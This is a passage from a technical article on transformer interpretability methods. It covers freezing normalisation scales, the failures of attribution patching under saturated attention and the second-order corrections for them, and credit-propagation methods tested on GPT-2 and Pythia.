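$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{frozen}}}{E_{\text{free}}}$$

The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for six entropy neurons, and in some cases freezing the scale removed all but a small fraction of the effect.

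An early layer's output passes through many normalisations before the last one, so one can adapt the test by first freezing only the final scale, then freezing the scales in all later layers as well, and comparing both results with the ordinary total effect. If the damage disappears when all the scales are frozen, the layer mattered mainly by changing the length of the residual stream.

Freezing the normalization scale gives a strange result at a token with a massive activation, such as the first token. If an experimenter zeroes the huge values and lets the scale recompute, the scale falls to the size of the ordinary values, and the token looks ordinary to later layers. If the experimenter freezes the scale, dividing by it still shrinks the ordinary values to almost nothing, so the token looks almost blank. The difference between these two interventions doesn't measure a route that existed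 in the intact model.

A model without normalisation avoids the problem. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaced every LayerNorm division in GPT-2 with division by a fixed number, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. After this, setting the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium to their mean activations no longer changed the loss. The model also became overconfident, as one would expect if those neurons normally limit its confidence.

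Repeating the four steps in a model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm would show whether the damage from removing an early layer depends on a changing scale. But fine-tuning also changes the model in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the version without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads with an attention sink fell much less, from 55.3% to 45.3%. The altered model is therefore poorly suited to testing whether the original needs its massive activation, though it is further evidence that sinks can exist without extreme length.

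### Gradient estimates and saturated attention

Patching every component takes one run per component, and a 1,024-token prompt gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching estimates all the total effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

$$\text{estimated change} = (z' - z)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}$$

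Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this straight-line estimate fails when attention is saturated, that is, when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. Suppose a score of 6 gives that token a weight of 0.9975, and patching lowers the score to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of the softmax at a score of 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop is $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$, which is more than 40 times too small.

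To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computing than two further forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it recovered many queries and keys that the ordinary estimate had ranked far too low. But the correction applies only to the queries and keys themselves. The estimate for an early head that supplies them still uses the gradient through the flat part of the softmax, so it can miss the heads that matter most for steering attention.

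The estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −1.2, the total is −0.2. An estimate that makes the indirect effect 15% too small gives −1.02, which shrinks the total to −0.02. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the results. An early layer with no direct effect can be missed in the same way if its effects through two indirect routes oppose each other, as they do for the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small.

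Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds, and not to the curve of the patched component's own activation function. They add the next term of the Taylor series, where $\delta = z' - z$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\text{corrected change} = \delta\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z} + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

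In the query-times-key example, the straight-line estimate for removing the layer is a loss of 4. The second term accounts for the interaction between query and key, which lowers the estimate by 1 to the exact loss of 3. But when several components change together, correcting each one separately still leaves out the interactions between them.

The estimate is less reliable when the second term is large relative to the first. Zhang and Wang suggest checking components where this ratio is above about 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off.

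One of their examples is head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which feeds the keys of the induction heads. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, while Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous-token head.) It ranked seventh by activation patching but 27th by the straight-line estimate, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, so the rule flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

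The correction can also overshoot. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Dividing the change into five small steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18%.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that attribution patching was no more accurate in GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, which had seemed a likely cause of these errors. Other nonlinearities in the network, including the softmax, could still cause them. For an early layer, it is therefore best to use gradients only to choose which routes to test, and then to patch those routes.

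### Attribution without intervention

Chen and colleagues also propose UNPACK, a method that leaves the model unchanged. It holds the attention weights and MLP activations at their values from one ordinary run. Starting from the direct logit attributions, it passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that supplied its inputs. At each attention head, it passes back one third of the credit through the queries, one third through the keys and one third through the values.

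On the name task in GPT-2 small, this method recovered connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. Among the attention heads after the first layer, the S-inhibition heads were typically the top contributors to the name movers' queries, but only tenth for their keys. A score that ignores later attention patterns wouldn't show this difference. But because the method always divides credit equally between queries, keys and values, it is better at ranking the inputs to one of them than at showing which of the three matters most.

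First-layer components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. To check whether this credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with similar ones in which no name occurs twice. Components that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero) appeared among the contributors 30–70 percentage points less often on the new prompts, while those in the first layer appeared about as often as before. They suggest that the first layer acts like a constant offset here.

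That would fit either a fixed vector that later layers depend on or word representations that the model builds for every text. Mean ablation can separate these explanations, which credit alone can't do. Chen and colleagues say that a large contribution doesn't imply that the model needs the component. Their method also treats the normalisation scale as constant, so it misses effects like those of entropy neurons.

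A different measure from the same work does predict damage. It scores how strongly a component's output affects the inputs of later heads or MLPs. Chen and colleagues compared this score with the rise in perplexity when they removed the output from those inputs only. Within layers, the rank correlation averaged between 0.72 and 0.96, depending on the model and the kind of input. The score is therefore a reasonable way to choose candidates for step 4. However, they removed the output by subtracting it, which is a form of zero ablation, so some of the damage the score predicts may be spoofing.

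None of these scores shows what information in an early layer's output attracts a later head's attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic explain attention patterns through interactions between features, which are parts of the model's internal state that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. They add the results to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few small parts, some of which correspond to categories of meaning. If step 4 points to queries or keys, such methods can suggest which property makes them match. An experimenter could then replace only that part of the early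 layer's output and check whether the later head stops attending to the right token.
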